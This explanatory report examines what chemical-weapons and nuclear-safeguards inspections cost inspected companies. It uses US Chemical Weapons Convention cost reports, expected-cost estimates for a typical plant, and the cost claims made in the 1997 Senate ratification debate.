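# What treaty inspections cost the companies and facility operators that are inspected

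## What does treaty verification ask of a company, and which costs fall on it?

In treaty verification, an international body checks whether states are complying with an arms-control agreement. When the agreement controls something that civilian industry also makes or uses, part of the checking takes place at private companies. They file reports with their government, receive inspectors, and in some cases run a plant with the inspectorate's cameras and seals in place. A company's compliance cost is whatever it spends or loses because of this, excluding what the inspectorate or the government spends.

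Two regimes have inspected civilian facilities for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an independent body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the system for verifying that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Data-center operators, cloud providers and chip makers could face some of the same kinds of cost if states verified an AI agreement in a similar way.

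### From the treaty to the chemical plant

Only states are parties to the CWC, so its requirements reach chemical companies through national law. Article VI of the treaty, as published by the OPCW, requires each state to place certain chemicals, and the plants that handle them, under verification. The state must submit declarations every year and give inspectors access. Article VII requires each state to pass laws that bind the people and firms on its territory, and to name a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW.

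The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests and to let OPCW inspectors in to check it, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). About 350 organizations deal with the UK National Authority (UKNA) each year. UKNA compiles their figures into a national declaration, due in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the calendar year. The OPCW then picks sites and sends a team to compare the declaration with the plant and its records. A firm that keeps inadequate records or denies the team sufficient access can be prosecuted, according to UKNA's guide for inspected sites, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

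Other countries link companies to the treaty differently. India's CWC Act of 2000 gives the convention the force of law and requires a government officer to accompany the inspectors, according to NACWC, the Indian National Authority. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 27 of the 193 member states had passed no implementing law or reported none by the end of July 2025. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, the OPCW (2026) had received declarations for 2025 from 66 states with something to declare. Two firms making the same chemical can therefore face different burdens depending on the country they are in.

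How much a firm has to do also depends on what it makes. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how widely they are used in commerce. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk are called other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Inspectors are interested in them because their equipment could be converted to make more dangerous chemicals. US documents call the unlisted chemicals UDOCs, and British documents call them DOCs. The everyday examples below come from *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock 2000), testimony to Congress from the federal audit office. The thresholds and time limits come from UKNA.

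| Category | Character | Example | Open to inspection when a site | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Has any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for ballpoint ink or mustard gas | Makes, processes or consumes over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
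| Schedule 3 | Large commercial use | Phosphorus trichloride, for insecticides or sarin | Makes over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPF | Unlisted organic chemicals | Acetone, for nail polish remover | Makes over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspectors may stay up to another 24 hours to write their report. The duty to declare can begin well below the inspection threshold, at 30 tonnes for unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The inspectorate had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

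### From the treaty to the nuclear operator

Nuclear safeguards apply to operators in a similar way. A non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty concludes an agreement with the IAEA, based on the standard text in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The state agrees to accept safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities and to keep a national system of accounting for that material. National regulations and license conditions turn these commitments into work for the operator.

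Accountancy is the core of the work. The operator divides the site into "material balance areas", measures what each one receives, produces, ships and loses, and periodically takes inventory. IAEA inspectors check the results and make their own measurements. For each area, they calculate how much material is unaccounted for over the period, with a margin of error. Seals and cameras, known as containment and surveillance, cover the time between visits. The number of inspection days an operator must accept has been a subject of bargaining in its own right.

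The burden is uneven here too, and on a larger scale. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025) points out that the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty do not accept safeguards as comprehensively as the other members do. China had 30 reactors under construction in August 2024, and none of them will come under IAEA safeguards.

### Who pays for what

In both regimes, each party generally covers its own costs. Member states fund the OPCW in shares that follow the United Nations scale of contributions. As an exception, the CWC normally requires a state that possesses chemical weapons or weapons plants to pay both for destroying them and for verifying their destruction. Article VI, on civilian industry, has no such clause, so a company that makes acetone is not billed for the inspectors' salaries. The IAEA's members likewise pay for its inspectors, through a regular safeguards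 budget that Findlay puts at €167.7 million a year for 2024 and 2025.

Governments pay for the officials who accompany inspectors. A British escort team usually consists of two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defense laboratory at Porton Down. In the United States, Brock found that Commerce and Defense Department staff accompanied the inspectors, an FBI official was on site for counterintelligence, and the government covered their salaries and travel. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the host state arranges the inspectors' hotel and transport, and the OPCW reimburses the state.

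The company bears the cost of its own staff and premises, along with any losses it suffers. UKNA asks an inspected site to provide a lockable room with power and a telephone line, preferably a second room for the government team, staff who know each plant and can show the inspectors around, several kinds of records, any special protective clothing, and lunch for everybody. If the inspectors want to analyze samples on site, they also need about 20 square meters of laboratory space.

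Paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153 contains the nuclear version of the rule. In an agreement with a member of the IAEA, "each party thereto shall bear the expense it incurs" in carrying out its responsibilities. The parties are the state and the Agency, not the operator, so this clause gives the operator no right to reimbursement. Each government decides whether to compensate its operators for routine work.

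The same paragraph contains an exception that does mention private persons. If the state "or persons under its jurisdiction" incur extraordinary expenses because of a specific request by the Agency, the Agency repays them, "provided that it has agreed in advance to do so". Those are demanding conditions. The expense has to be out of the ordinary, a word the paragraph leaves undefined; it has to follow from a specific request; and an operator who spends the money first and asks afterwards has no right to repayment under the clause. The Agency is more generous about additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request, whose cost it bears in any case. (A state outside the IAEA has to refund the Agency's own safeguards expenses in full, but the exception for extraordinary expenses still applies.)

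American operators can find both promises in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *§ 75.46 Expenses*. The Commission tells them, for example through a license condition, which extraordinary items the IAEA has agreed to repay. Neither promise seems to cover the salaries of staff who keep the accounts and host ordinary visits.

Companies probably get more protection from limits on what inspectors may do than from any repayment, because limits prevent costs while repayment only moves them to someone else. INFCIRC/153 calls for safeguards that avoid "undue interference" in the operation of facilities and restricts the Agency to the minimum information it needs. The CWC's rules require inspectors to avoid unnecessarily delaying a plant's operation, forbid them to operate it themselves, and cap the opening briefing at three hours.

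### Kinds of cost

Brock asked the first seven US companies that hosted OPCW inspections what they had spent, and their answers ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, partly because they counted different costs. One company included preparing its initial declaration and briefing executives at headquarters afterwards, and another included a practice inspection. Others counted only what they spent between the government's announcement of the visit and the inspectors' departure. A total is hard to interpret without knowing which of the following costs it includes.

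Record-keeping and declarations are a company's first duties under treaty verification, and they often affect more companies than inspections do. A company has to find out whether its activities are declarable, collect the quantities, file on schedule and keep the supporting records. For listed chemicals, inspectors reconstruct a mass balance from records of production, purchases, sales, waste and losses, going back three calendar years at Schedule 1 and 2 sites and one at Schedule 3 sites. Many firms do paperwork without ever becoming eligible for a routine inspection. In Britain, 253 organizations supplied data in 2025 on listed chemicals in quantities too small for an individual declaration.

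Preparing for and hosting a visit covers everything from the telephone call announcing it to the last comment on the inspectors' report. This includes rehearsals, the opening briefing, tours, interviews, escorting by company employees, and training for staff who might meet an inspector.

Downtime is time when a plant or computer stops or runs slowly because of verification. One of Brock's seven companies suspended operations during its inspection for safety reasons and counted the estimated lost business as a cost, while the others kept running. The treaty did not require the stoppage, but it resulted from the inspection, so a definition that excluded it would understate what verification cost that company.

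Installed equipment means devices that stay on site when inspectors leave. The CWC provides for on-site instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, and nuclear plants have seals, cameras and sensors. Even if the inspectorate supplies a device for free, the operator may have to find space and power for it, adapt the plant around it, and give technicians access.

Protecting confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and sensitive commercial data, takes work before and during a visit. Among Brock's seven companies, one moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom, another covered the labels on pipes, and a third cleared sensitive information from control-room screens before the inspectors entered. Some wrote summary sheets because the raw production data would have revealed too much. These steps took modest labor. A leak would cost a company more, but none of the seven reported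 one.

### Cash, time and rare losses

Most of these costs probably don't show up as invoices. Two of Brock's companies hired outside lawyers, while others used their own. Using in-house lawyers adds little or nothing to that month's cash spending, but it delays their other work, which is also a cost. Putting a price on their time is somewhat arbitrary. Some of the companies multiplied hours by actual wages, others used a standard rate, and one left out employee benefits. Costs would be easier to compare if companies reported hours worked instead of dollars and listed cash spending separately.

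Costs also differ in how often they arise. Declarations recur every year. Setting up a record system or fitting a camera mount is mostly a one-off, though equipment needs upkeep. A leak or a botched restart may never happen. For a single site, a rough expected yearly cost is

C = D + E + n × (H + q × L)

where D is the yearly cost of records and declarations, E the yearly share of installed equipment, n the number of visits per year, H the cost of hosting one (including protective measures and any planned downtime), q the chance that a visit causes a serious loss, and L the size of that loss.

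A company's expected yearly cost depends heavily on how often it is inspected. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the OPCW made 16 inspections of British producers of unlisted organic chemicals from 2021 to 2025, while organizations in that category filed 352 annual declarations, or about 22 for every inspection. At that rate, a visit that costs $20,000 to host adds only about $900 to the expected yearly cost, and a few days of clerical work on declarations could easily cost more.

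Averages are misleading for the term q × L. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 plants each spend $20,000 on an inspection and that one of them also loses $5 million because a process will not restart. The average cost is $70,000, which is more than three times what 99 of the plants paid and less than a seventieth of what the other one paid. A manager deciding whether to support a treaty would want to know about the possible $5 million loss and who would cover it.

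Small samples tend to miss such events. If one inspection in 100 goes badly wrong, there is a 93 percent chance (0.99 to the seventh power) that seven inspections include no such case. The lack of reported leaks at Brock's seven companies is therefore evidence against frequent leaks but only weak evidence against rare ones. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, seven visits without a leak rule out only a leak rate above roughly 35 percent. A company may also never learn that a competitor has its recipe, so the number of reported leaks is at best a lower bound.

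## What does a chemical company spend on declarations and inspections?

The most detailed cost records come from the United States, where every inspected plant must report its inspection costs to the government. In the latest figures, from 2025, the average was $11,928. A plant that makes unlisted chemicals also spends about five hours a year preparing its declaration. Both numbers have weaknesses, and the government's estimate of the hours an inspection takes is inconsistent with its estimate of the cost. Still, an ordinary inspection seems to cost a US company between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars, unless production stops.

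### An inspection from the plant's side

Take a US plant that makes several thousand tonnes of acetone a year. The OPCW has to give the US government at least 120 hours' notice of a visit, and the Commerce Department notifies the plant. The company then has four hours to consent, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999), a study of how the US rules would affect small firms. If it doesn't consent, the department seeks a search warrant. (The Bureau of Export Administration was the branch of the Commerce Department that wrote the rules. Its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs them today.)

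The plant has the rest of the notice period to prepare. In a handbook for companies that expect an inspection, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises them above all to check their declaration, write a thorough briefing and identify their confidential information.

Inspectors can see more than the declaration contains. A company that makes unlisted chemicals does not have to name them and reports their quantity only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. During an inspection, though, the plant must give inspectors access to its records on the movement of the declared chemicals, their feedstocks and their products into, around and out of the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Regulations and Handbook and Forms* clarifies that this duty covers records up to the date of the inspection. A team that arrives in January can therefore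 ask about production that the company has not yet declared.

A visit to a plant of this kind typically takes two days, probably partly because the 24-hour limit on the inspection doesn't include the opening briefing or the closing discussion of the findings. Between these meetings, the inspectors tour the plant and read records, accompanied by a government "host team". The company's employees work alongside the host team, but only federal officials may negotiate on behalf of the United States. The company still needs its own engineers on hand to explain the equipment.

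Some inspection work falls outside office hours. The Bureau of Export Administration considered limiting inspections to the normal working day and concluded that this would cost companies more. At eight hours a day, the 96 hours allowed at a Schedule 2 plant would take 12 days.

After the inspectors present their preliminary findings at the end of an inspection, the company has 90 days to report its total inspection costs to the Commerce Department, under section 716.9 of the US regulations. Breaking the total down into staff, records and any shutdown is optional. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the President to report the combined costs of US firms to Congress each year, along with the names of any that claim to have lost trade secrets.

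### The 2025 figures

US agencies have to estimate the burden of the paperwork they impose, and they renew the estimate every few years. For the CWC, the latest is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, from 2025. Its main figures are these:

| Item | Per inspection | All US industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
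| Inspections | | 21 |
| Cost that companies reported | $11,928 | $250,488 |
| Cost to the government of hosting | $24,731 | $519,351 |
| Company hours on inspections | 577 | 12,117 |
| Company hours on declarations and related filings | | 3,698 |
| Value of all company hours at $56.52 each | | $893,863 |

The US government spends about twice as much on an inspection as the company does. That spending covers the host team's salaries, travel and equipment, the testing of the inspectors' instruments, and the FBI's costs. If the government billed companies for this, an inspection would cost them roughly three times as much as it does now.

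The figure of 577 hours is harder to accept, because at $56.52 an hour it comes to about $32,600, which is 2.7 times the $11,928 average that companies reported. The hourly rate is the basic pay of a mid-level federal employee and excludes benefits and overhead. In some earlier renewals the Bureau added 20 percent for overhead, and doing so here would widen the gap by raising the total to about $39,100.

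The statement gives two sources for the 577 hours. According to the main text, they are an average of the hours companies reported after real inspections. According to a footnote, they come from practice inspections at one Schedule 1 plant and one Schedule 2 plant before the rules took effect, plus the time needed to write the cost report.

The footnote is almost certainly right. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999), published six months before inspectors first visited a US company, gives an average of 576.33 hours from such a pair of practice inspections. The renewals of 2009, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2025 all use the figure 577, although the number and type of plants inspected changed between renewals, which would have changed an average of real reports.

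The practice inspections also produced a cost estimate of $54,172 per visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security later replaced it with the costs that companies reported, but kept their estimate of hours. As a result, the Bureau's 2019 renewal lists 577 hours and a "labor cost" of $7,017 for the same inspection. That implies a wage of about $12 an hour for a team likely to include chemists, engineers and lawyers.

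The figure of 577 hours is probably too high for a typical visit today. Inspections at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants are the longest, and the United States currently has no declared Schedule 1 production plants. The 1999 estimate also included time to gather material for a draft "facility agreement", a site-specific contract on how inspections will run, but only two US plants have ever had one.

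A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. If five employees each spend two ten-hour days with the inspectors, and the plant spends another 12 working days on preparation, the total is 196 hours, or about $11,100 at the federal rate. The staffing figures are invented, but the total is close to the reported average, whereas 577 hours would mean 72 full working days for a two-day visit.

The reported costs may be too low, though, because companies decide for themselves what to count and can easily leave out a manager's lost week. The Bureau also warns of indirect costs that it cannot quantify, such as profitable work that employees would otherwise have done. For a visit without a shutdown, $12,000 looks like a reasonable central estimate and $33,000 a cautious upper one.

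This choice affects both the industry's total burden and the share that comes from declarations. By the official hours, inspections make up 77 percent of companies' burden and declarations 23 percent. Pricing the declaration hours at $56.52 each and using the reported cost of inspections instead of their official hours gives about $209,000 for declarations and $250,000 for inspections. Declarations are then nearly half of the total, which falls from $893,863 to about $460,000 a year.

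The 2025 numbers also call for care because the counts of filings and inspections are probably seven years old. All seven counts of filings received, from 363 declarations of unlisted chemicals down to four notices of Schedule 1 trade, are identical to those in the 2019 renewal, which date from 2018. The number of inspections is also the same. The average costs per inspection are new, but the total company cost is exactly 21 times the rounded average, which suggests that it was calculated from that average.

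### What a declaration takes

The hours for declarations come from an even smaller test, in which nine companies tried out the forms before the rules took effect. Four of them filled in the four-page form for unlisted chemicals and needed 5.3 hours on average, or 1.325 hours a page. Two filled in the Schedule 3 form and needed 2.5 hours. Officials estimated 10.6 hours for the Schedule 1 form and 11.9 hours for the Schedule 2 form by multiplying the time per page by the number of pages.

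These times have hardly changed since 1999, even though companies can now file online. At the 2025 rate, a year's declaration costs about $300 for a plant that makes unlisted chemicals, $140 for a Schedule 3 plant and $670 for a Schedule 2 plant. A Schedule 2 plant usually files more than one form a year, because it must also declare what it plans to make.

Most of the time spent on a declaration goes into collecting the data. A plant whose activities have not changed can send a one-page certificate instead of the full form. The Bureau estimates that this saves only 12 minutes of typing, because someone still has to look up the quantities to know that nothing has changed.

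Companies can't copy the figures for their declarations from their environmental reports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those reports leave out some of the chemicals, cover manufacturers but not companies that process or consume chemicals, and are due later. But companies usually have the underlying records already. The bureau asked nine Schedule 2 plants how long it would take to keep records proving that nobody had diverted their chemicals. Five answered, and all five were already keeping them.

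Companies must keep supporting records for five years. The 2019 renewal listed storage as a separate cost, estimated at $71,808 a year for the whole industry on the assumption that every filing took up part of an office with a filing cabinet. The 2025 statement omits this cost because the records are now electronic.

A company that spends a week finding out that it has nothing to declare sends in no form, so the totals don't include its hours. The Bureau also excludes filings that it returned as unnecessary. The amount of uncounted work depends on how clear the rules are, and the burden is probably heaviest for smaller firms without a regulatory department.

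What a company spends also depends on how its government reads the treaty. The 1999 assessment by the Bureau of Export Administration gives the example of a site with three plants that produced 90, 30 and 10 kilograms of a Schedule 2 chemical with a declaration threshold of 100 kilograms. Together the plants exceed the threshold, but no single plant does, so under the US reading the site has nothing to declare. The United States also exempted food ingredients and oil refinery products from the rules on unlisted chemicals.

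Companies in other countries may have to report more. According to the same assessment, some governments had imposed "much broader reporting requirements" and then decided what to send to The Hague. The British practice of collecting data on small quantities from 253 organizations fits that description. US declaration costs are therefore likely to be at the low end, and may understate what a multinational company spends on declarations for its plants elsewhere.

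### Fifteen years of reported costs

The earlier renewals allow a comparison over time. The 2009 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, and the 2015 figures come from its *Paperwork Reduction Act Analysis* (2016). The last column is the company's cost divided by the federal hourly rate in the same document.

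| Fiscal year | Inspections | Average company cost | Government cost per inspection | Hours that the company cost would buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 21 | $9,743 | $24,118 | 253 |
| 2012 | 19 | $8,514 | $20,625 | 200 |
| 2015 | 14 | $7,218 | $15,686 | 166 |
| 2018 | 21 | $7,017 | $18,343 | 148 |
| 2025 statement | 21 | $11,928 | $24,731 | 211 |

The average cost per company fell by 28 percent from 2009 to 2018, before adjusting for inflation, and then rose by 70 percent. Federal pay rose by only 19 percent between the last two renewals, so wages explain a small part of the increase.

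Officials predicted this decline in 1999, expecting costs to drop as companies got used to the process. Experience may explain part of it, but most plants that make unlisted chemicals are inspected too rarely to get much practice. The mix of plants inspected also matters. Inspectors visited no Schedule 3 plants in fiscal 2018, for example, and none of the renewals gives a separate average for each type of plant. The government's own costs fell partly because it sent smaller host teams, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2013 renewal.

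The later increase could come from a single plant. If there really were 21 inspections both times, companies' total reported costs rose by about $103,000. One precautionary shutdown or one expensive legal team could account for all of that, even if the other 20 companies paid much the same as before. A median would help show whether the typical cost rose, but the Bureau publishes only averages. Six years earlier, a forecast based on the same source would have been $7,000, so $11,928 may not predict future costs well.

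### Shutdowns

Only one of the seven companies Brock described stopped production for its inspection. His testimony from 2000 is still useful because, unlike the later averages, it describes individual companies. The companies reported their own costs, which ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, and his office did not audit them.

Brock attributed much of the variation in reported costs to differences in accounting. The Commerce Department had told companies to report a total without giving them detailed guidance on what to include. Two companies counted only labor and travel, while others added conference rooms, photocopiers and deliveries. Two set up a special cost code to track the inspection. Another thought a cost code would be an unnecessary expense for something that happened so rarely.

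Brock's sample was also unusual, because all nine US industrial sites that the OPCW had inspected by September 2000 made or used Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. He expected visits to other plants to cost less because those visits are shorter. He also expected hosting costs at Schedule 1 plants to fall with practice, since inspectors come often.

The later totals show that expensive shutdowns have been rare. In fiscal 2015, the 14 inspected plants reported $101,055 in total, less than the highest cost reported by any one of Brock's seven companies. The yearly total was $204,599 in 2009, $161,773 in 2012 and $147,356 in 2018. A single reported loss can't exceed the total for its year, so none of the 75 inspections in those four years led to a reported loss above about $205,000.

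Averages of $7,000 to $12,000 would be very hard to explain if inspections regularly interrupted production at large chemical plants. Some plants may still have stopped production without reporting the loss, since nobody checks the totals. A plant may also schedule maintenance during the visit, so that the stoppage costs little extra.

### Trade secrets and publicity

Brock's testimony was meant to inform a debate about a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators were discussing inspections under it, and drug companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations. Chemical companies had voiced the same fears before the United States joined the CWC.

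The seven companies believed they had protected their secrets while still satisfying the inspectors. Besides moving barrels, covering pipe labels and clearing screens, they kept escorts with the inspectors throughout, and one covered its procedures manuals. The treaty allows such measures as long as the plant can still demonstrate that it complies. A company that hides too much has to do extra work to prove its compliance another way, such as writing summary sheets, as some companies did.

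Companies also have legal protection for information that physical measures don't protect. OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them during their employment and for five years afterwards. The OPCW has to investigate alleged breaches, and in serious cases it can waive an inspector's immunity so that a national court can act. US law exempts confidential business information from public release and provides for fines and prison for people who willfully disclose it. The United States also used its right to reject individual inspectors, and barred Cuban and Iranian nationals.

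None of this compensates a company whose secret gets out, though it may deter a leak. Five years is also short for a production process that stays in use for decades. The companies' confidence is weak evidence on this point because they spoke within months of their inspections, when a competitor was unlikely to have used stolen information yet.

The seven companies reported no bad publicity either. An industry official described the worst case to Brock as a small technical error leading to a headline about a failed chemical weapons inspection. Some of the companies said nothing in public, including one whose neighbors had already objected to the plant being close to their houses. Others talked to the community beforehand, and one of these thought secrecy would do more damage than openness. Either approach takes some staff time, but probably very little compared with the inspection itself.

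### Sampling and analysis

If inspectors analyze samples on site, the company has to provide laboratory space and more safety supervision, and the visit may take longer. Sampling can also produce waste. Companies commenting on the US rules in 1999 asked who would dispose of equipment contaminated during an inspection, and the Bureau of Export Administration left this to agreements with individual plants.

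A sample can also reveal more than a tour. Brock pointed out that in the drug industry, a competitor might learn enough from a sample of the product to gain an advantage. Covering a pipe label doesn't help if an instrument can identify what is inside the pipe. A company may therefore want its own chemists present during the analysis, although the US sources don't give a cost for this.

The renewals give a rough ceiling on the cost to a company of an inspection with sampling. Since 2013, each has mentioned one such inspection, at a Schedule 2 plant, among those included in its average. In fiscal 2015, the 14 companies reported $101,055 in all. If the 13 without sampling spent at least $5,000 each, the one with sampling spent no more than about $36,000. The same calculation for 2018, with 20 other plants, gives a ceiling of about $47,000. Sampling therefore seems to cost a company tens of thousands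 of dollars at most, and perhaps far less. However, the $5,000 is an assumption, slightly below the cheapest of Brock's seven, and the sentence about sampling may have been copied from one renewal to the next.

The OPCW has never used permanent monitoring instruments at a commercial site in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects any extra burden from them to be negligible, mainly because it expects the OPCW to use them rarely. The OPCW would also have to buy, install and maintain the equipment.

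### When a company pays for the government's help

A private plant can ask the U.S. government to help it prepare for an inspection. Under 22 U.S.C. § 6729, the Secretary of Defense may provide this help, and the owner normally has to repay the cost.

Small businesses are exempt from repaying the Defense Department, and the US National Authority repays it instead. The same applies to companies that handle no Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals and that, in the previous year, made at least 30 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals or of unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, or at least 200 tonnes of unlisted chemicals in general.

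An acetone producer would therefore get the help for free, as long as it doesn't deal in the more sensitive chemicals. This condition applies to the whole company, so a large producer could apparently lose the exemption because another of its US sites uses a Schedule 2 chemical. The companies that pay are mostly larger ones that face the longest inspections and are most likely to want help.

It is unclear how often anyone has paid for such help. The section covers only help from the Defense Department, and the Commerce Department runs its own seminars and preparatory visits. Brock found that the government had paid the salaries and travel of the federal staff who helped the first seven companies prepare, although all seven handled Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals.

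### The expected yearly cost of a plant making unlisted chemicals

These figures are enough to fill in the formula from the previous section, C = D + E + n × (H + q × L), for the acetone plant. The calculation rests on the following assumptions:

| Term | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, declarations | $300 a year | 5.3 hours at $56.52 |
| E, installed equipment | $0 | Inspectors leave nothing behind at such plants |
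| n, inspections a year | 0.043 | 21 inspections among 492 filings for unlisted chemicals |
| H, hosting one inspection | $11,928 | The average in the 2025 statement |
| q × L, rare losses | $0 | Left out at first |

The result is an average of about $810 a year, of which $510 is for inspections. A company pays about $300 in most years and about $12,200 in a year when inspectors come, which at this rate is once every 23 years.

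The value of n is the least certain. Counting all 21 inspections as visits to plants with unlisted chemicals makes it too high, because some were at Schedule 2 plants. However, the 492 filings include amendments and some plants too small for inspection, which makes n too low. The last count of inspectable sites that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in its amendment was 546 for 2005, down from 650 for 1999. Using 546 instead of 492 would lower n to 0.038 and the total by about $50.

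Less favorable assumptions do not change the order of magnitude. If a visit takes the full 577 hours, the expected cost is about $1,700 a year. If only half of the inspections are at plants of this kind and each costs $7,017, as in 2018, the expected cost is about $450 a year.

The chance of an inspection also depends on how relevant a plant is to the treaty. The OPCW sorts plants with unlisted chemicals into three pools by relevance and draws roughly 70 percent of inspections from the most relevant pool, according to the OPCW (2023). If that pool holds a third of the plants and the same pattern applies in the United States, a plant in it would be inspected about once every 11 years on average, and its expected cost would be about $1,400 a year. A plant in either of the other pools would be inspected about once every 52 years, and its expected cost would be about $530 a year. An acetone plant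 whose equipment could not easily make anything more dangerous would probably be in one of those two pools.

Rare losses are the only item that could make these sums large. If one inspection in 1,000 led to a $5 million loss from a leak or a failed restart, the expected cost would rise by about $210 a year. At one in 100, it would rise by about $2,100, which is more than all the other costs combined.

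None of the 75 inspections described above led to a reported loss of that size, so the rate of such losses is unlikely to be above about 3.9 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With Brock's seven companies, the limit was 35 percent. But a rate of 3.9 percent would still add $8,400 a year, ten times the plant's other expected costs, so 75 inspections are too few to rule out that rare losses make up most of the expected cost. The record also misses leaks discovered late, because a company has to file its cost report within 90 days.

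## Did the costs predicted before the chemical treaty come true?

The predicted costs mostly did not come true, at least for routine inspections. In April 1997, shortly before the Senate voted on the CWC, an opponent told senators that an inspection could cost a company $10,000 to $500,000. Since 2009, inspected US plants have reported average costs of about $7,000 to $12,000. After adjusting for inflation, even the bottom of the 1997 range is higher than all of these averages. The top of the range is harder to judge because it came from estimates for large or secret defense sites, and some of the worst fears concerned a type of inspection that is not known to have taken place at a US plant.

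### Trial inspections and the Pentagon's estimate

While diplomats were negotiating the treaty, governments held trial inspections at plants in their own countries. By 1993 they had held more than 200, seven of them in the United States, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The first US trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The company put its cost at $10,000, which covered 100 hours of preparation and the use of its own laboratory. Industry representatives doubted that this figure was a useful guide to the cost of a real inspection, which would involve foreigners and probably different procedures.

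In an earlier study, *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, Ross, Sams and Wright (1991) reviewed more than 40 trials for the US arms control agency and estimated what the future inspectorate would cost. They declined to give any figure for companies, listing only the kinds of cost to expect, including lost production and leaked secrets. They thought the amounts would depend on the number of inspections and even more on the procedures, which negotiators had not settled.

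The Office of Technology Assessment took its upper estimate from the Defense Department, which thought that preparing a facility could cost as much as $200,000 to $500,000 if it was particularly large and complex and did secret work, such as making materials for stealth aircraft. The money would pay for training escorts, covering equipment and holding practice inspections. The Office suspected that the estimate was too high because some of the spending would happen only once, the department had probably assumed too many staff, and plants would get better at hosting inspectors. A plant that shut down or moved a production line to protect its secrets could also face costs in this range, but the Office expected that to be rare.

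The Office thought the reporting requirements would add only slightly to large firms' paperwork but would be "proportionately more onerous" for small firms. It also expected companies to pay for inspections themselves and perhaps pass some of the cost on to customers.

Forecasts of government spending were much larger. GAO's *Arms Control* (1994), a report by the federal audit office, put planned US spending at $717 million over six years. That total included research, aid to Russia and inspections of Russian sites, so it is of little use for estimating what a chemical company would pay.

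### The case against ratification

The Senate was due to consider the treaty in September 1996, but the treaty's supporters postponed the vote because they weren't sure of winning, according to Bowman's briefing for Congress, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Senator Pell, who favored the treaty, complained in a speech, *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), that weeks of heavy criticism had obscured its merits. The effect on business became central to the dispute, and most of the cost claims are in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing on 15 April.

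Perhaps the strongest testimony against the treaty's inspections came from Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees. He supported the treaty's aims and said the declaration would not be "unduly burdensome". Judging from environmental inspections, he thought a visit might cost up to $50,000, but he was much more worried about trade secrets. A maker of bulk chemicals can often buy its process from an engineering firm, so an inspector learns little that competitors don't already know. Dixie made small batches of specialty chemicals by methods it had developed itself. An inspector watching a reactor could learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and Dixie would lose its advantage in that product.

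Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official, offered some experimental evidence for this worry. In a trial at one chemical plant, analysts identified the product and some details of the process from soil and water collected outside the buildings. At another plant, they could detect a batch at least three weeks after production ended. She also warned that residue in the inspectors' instruments could reveal secrets later. A company could prevent this by buying the contaminated parts for about $15,000 per inspection.

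Other companies gave higher figures. Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and complete an inspection, not counting duplicate samples. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, thought compliance could cost its three US refineries $500,000 a year even without inspections. Kevin Kearns, who represented mid-sized family firms, gave a range of $10,000 to $500,000. He accepted that a form might take only 2.5 hours to fill in, but thought a company might need hundreds of hours to find out whether it used any of the chemicals.

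At the hearing, Bailey also cited the Defense Department's figures, applying them to defense facilities as the department had. Kearns gave the same upper limit as the department but applied it to inspections of individual companies in general. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a briefing by the Senate's Republican Policy Committee, likewise reports that critics cited the department's figures as a warning about direct costs to business.

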